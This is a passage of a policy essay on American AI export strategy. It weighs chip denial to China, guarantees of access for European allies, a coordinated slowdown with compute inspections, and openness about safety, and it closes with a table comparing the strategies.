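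Chinese companies would very likely come to rely on Nvidia's chips if they could, since several have gone to great lengths to get them. But Beijing can limit their purchases to what China needs while Huawei catches up, and then stop them. Sales on those terms would earn money and help China train better models without giving Washington much leverage. If so, refusing to sell also gives up less leverage than its critics think, because China would have escaped the threat of a cut-off anyway. Selling chips to create dependence makes more sense in countries that cannot afford to build their own.

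### Promising allies that they will keep access

Allies would rather buy American technology than replace it, provided they can count on keeping it. Reiners therefore wants the United States to guarantee Europeans access to its AI. He thinks the fear of a "kill switch" damages American plans for a shared supply chain. In his view, Washington adds to that fear by wanting loyalty while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient. He also sees an opportunity, because Europe has become more wary of China. France and Germany have proposed a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods.

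CEPA, the think tank that published his article, had earlier urged the United States to restore European trust and agree on AI export controls with Europe. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* adds that Washington will push its partners towards Chinese suppliers if it dismisses their wish to regulate and tax.

A useful promise could include a guarantee of access, to make a cut-off less likely, and a period of notice, to reduce the damage if one happens. A hospital with 90 days' warning can move to another model. The November chip rule gives data centres that already serve the affected Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the same evening. Europeans might reasonably ask for at least as much notice as those data centres received.

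Advance notice of a suspension is hard to promise in an emergency. If a model can help attackers find software flaws, a 90-day warning gives them 90 days to use it. A government could allow immediate suspensions of up to a week or two and require notice and consultation for anything longer. The Fable suspension lasted about eighteen days, slightly longer than that limit.

Such a promise would be more credible if Congress exempted certain allies from licences by law, because a president can withdraw an assurance as quickly as he gave it. Congress has done this for many military exports to Britain and Australia. Those exemptions took effect in September 2024, after both countries had shown that their export controls were comparable to America's. European governments might not like those terms, given France's worry about having to copy American chip controls.

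Companies can make promises too. In April 2025 Microsoft pledged to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland. But Lawfare, an American site on national security law, argues that no guarantee puts a cloud or AI system under American ownership completely beyond the US government's reach. It also distinguishes the kill switch from Washington's "long arm", its power to make companies hand over data stored abroad. A promise to keep services running would not address fears about that power.

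Mutual dependence could deter the United States from breaking its word. In August 2026 the State Department began a programme to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). As with the Dutch machines, such trade would deter Washington only if it thought allies might withhold their own supplies.

A stronger guarantee would be to put a copy of the model in an allied government's own data centre, to be run if the American service stopped. This would make the ally less vulnerable to a cutoff, but it would increase the risk of leaks and accidents, because thieves would have another place to steal the weights from and a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could no longer switch off every copy.

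### Slowing down together

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but if all its competitors slow down too, it can test more without falling behind. The added chance of losing the lead in the earlier formula for testing then falls close to zero, so almost any useful month of testing is worth it. A joint slowdown also spreads a shift in power over more years, which gives a leader time to compensate a frightened rival.

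The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had raised the idea in July 2026. Amodei took it up on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

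The companies chose the easiest step first. A developer that uses outside evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but can keep racing. Coordination requires companies to give up more, and they would probably need the government's approval because of the antitrust risk.

Advocates of an AI slowdown are unlikely to get one soon. Axios reported in September that President Trump considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needs, and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" the technology. His objection makes sense if the United States is winning, because slowing down would give up some of what it might win. A unilateral American slowdown could also fail quickly. The best open-weight models have recently lagged the leading models by less than six months, so they could catch up during a six-month pause.

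Beijing has its own reason to refuse, since an agreement that stopped both countries today would preserve the American lead. Moscow had the same objection to Baruch's plan. China might ask for more chips in return for a slowdown, and Washington would then have to give up part of its strategy of denial.

### What inspectors would need to see

A joint slowdown needs a limit that outsiders can check. Computing power is the most promising thing to limit, because frontier training takes large numbers of chips and very few factories can make them. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles let each side keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. Inspectors at TSMC's and SMIC's plants could similarly count most new AI chips.

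They would also have to know what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would check the records from a random sample of chips against it. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

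1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips in a data centre are being used for forbidden work, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The required sample is nearly the same size for a data centre with 20,000 chips as for one with a million, so inspectors can check even a large site with a small sample.

The method fails for chips that nobody has declared. Smugglers have moved an unknown number into China, and even the best data on large AI computers omit most of the world's capacity. Governments would have to find most of the existing chips before they could trust a count of new ones. Chinese regulators, already suspicious of the H20, might not welcome a chip that records its work for foreign inspectors.

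Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If developers learn to train the same model with half as many chips, a limit set this year permits a stronger model next year. The agreement would therefore need regular tests of what models can do, and evaluators with enough access to notice when a company hides its best model. The current US–China dialogue is far from this, because exchanging advice on testing does not let either government check the other's claims.

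### Openness and the fear of misuse

Cai's remedy, openness, is a fifth and less demanding possibility. In her *Qiushi* article, she also opposes treating every digital issue as a security matter. If China expected to keep buying American technology, it would have less reason to replace it.

But her remedy mostly addresses the fear of exclusion, and offers little to a government afraid of what others will do with the technology once they have it. The *Qiushi* article gives no test for deciding which security concerns are legitimate, and complains that AI safety gets priority while developing countries struggle to get their demands onto the agenda. Fair treatment does not make a hacking model less dangerous, though it may make the country that receives the model less inclined to use it.

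Openness about safety is easier to defend than openness about everything. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to nuclear weapons, partly hoping that Moscow would adopt similar ones. American and Chinese developers could share ways to contain AI agents or detect hidden loyalties in models without sharing the models themselves. Some of this knowledge would help the other side build more reliable weapons, but both countries would be safer if neither lost control of its systems.

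The table compares each strategy with a baseline of selling freely and developing as fast as possible. The entries are judgements, and those on leaks and loss of command have the least evidence behind them.

| Strategy | Substitution | Allied defection | Rivals' fear | Leaks | Loss of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Worse, though equipment controls slow the substitute | Worse if allies lose sales | Worse, because the lead grows and trade shrinks | Fewer legal users, but more reason to smuggle and steal | Better only if the leader uses the time to test |
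| Exporting dependence | Better in countries that trust the supply; little effect on China | Better at first; worse if buyers feel trapped | Somewhat worse as American influence spreads | Worse, with more users and sites to protect | Worse, because one failure reaches more countries |
| Restraint towards allies | Better among allies | Better if the promise is credible | Little change | Worse if allies hold copies of models | Worse if the promise delays an emergency shutdown |
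| Joint slowing | Little change unless controls ease | Uncertain; allies may fear a deal made without them | Better if inspections work | Mixed: more time for security, but inspectors learn secrets | Better |
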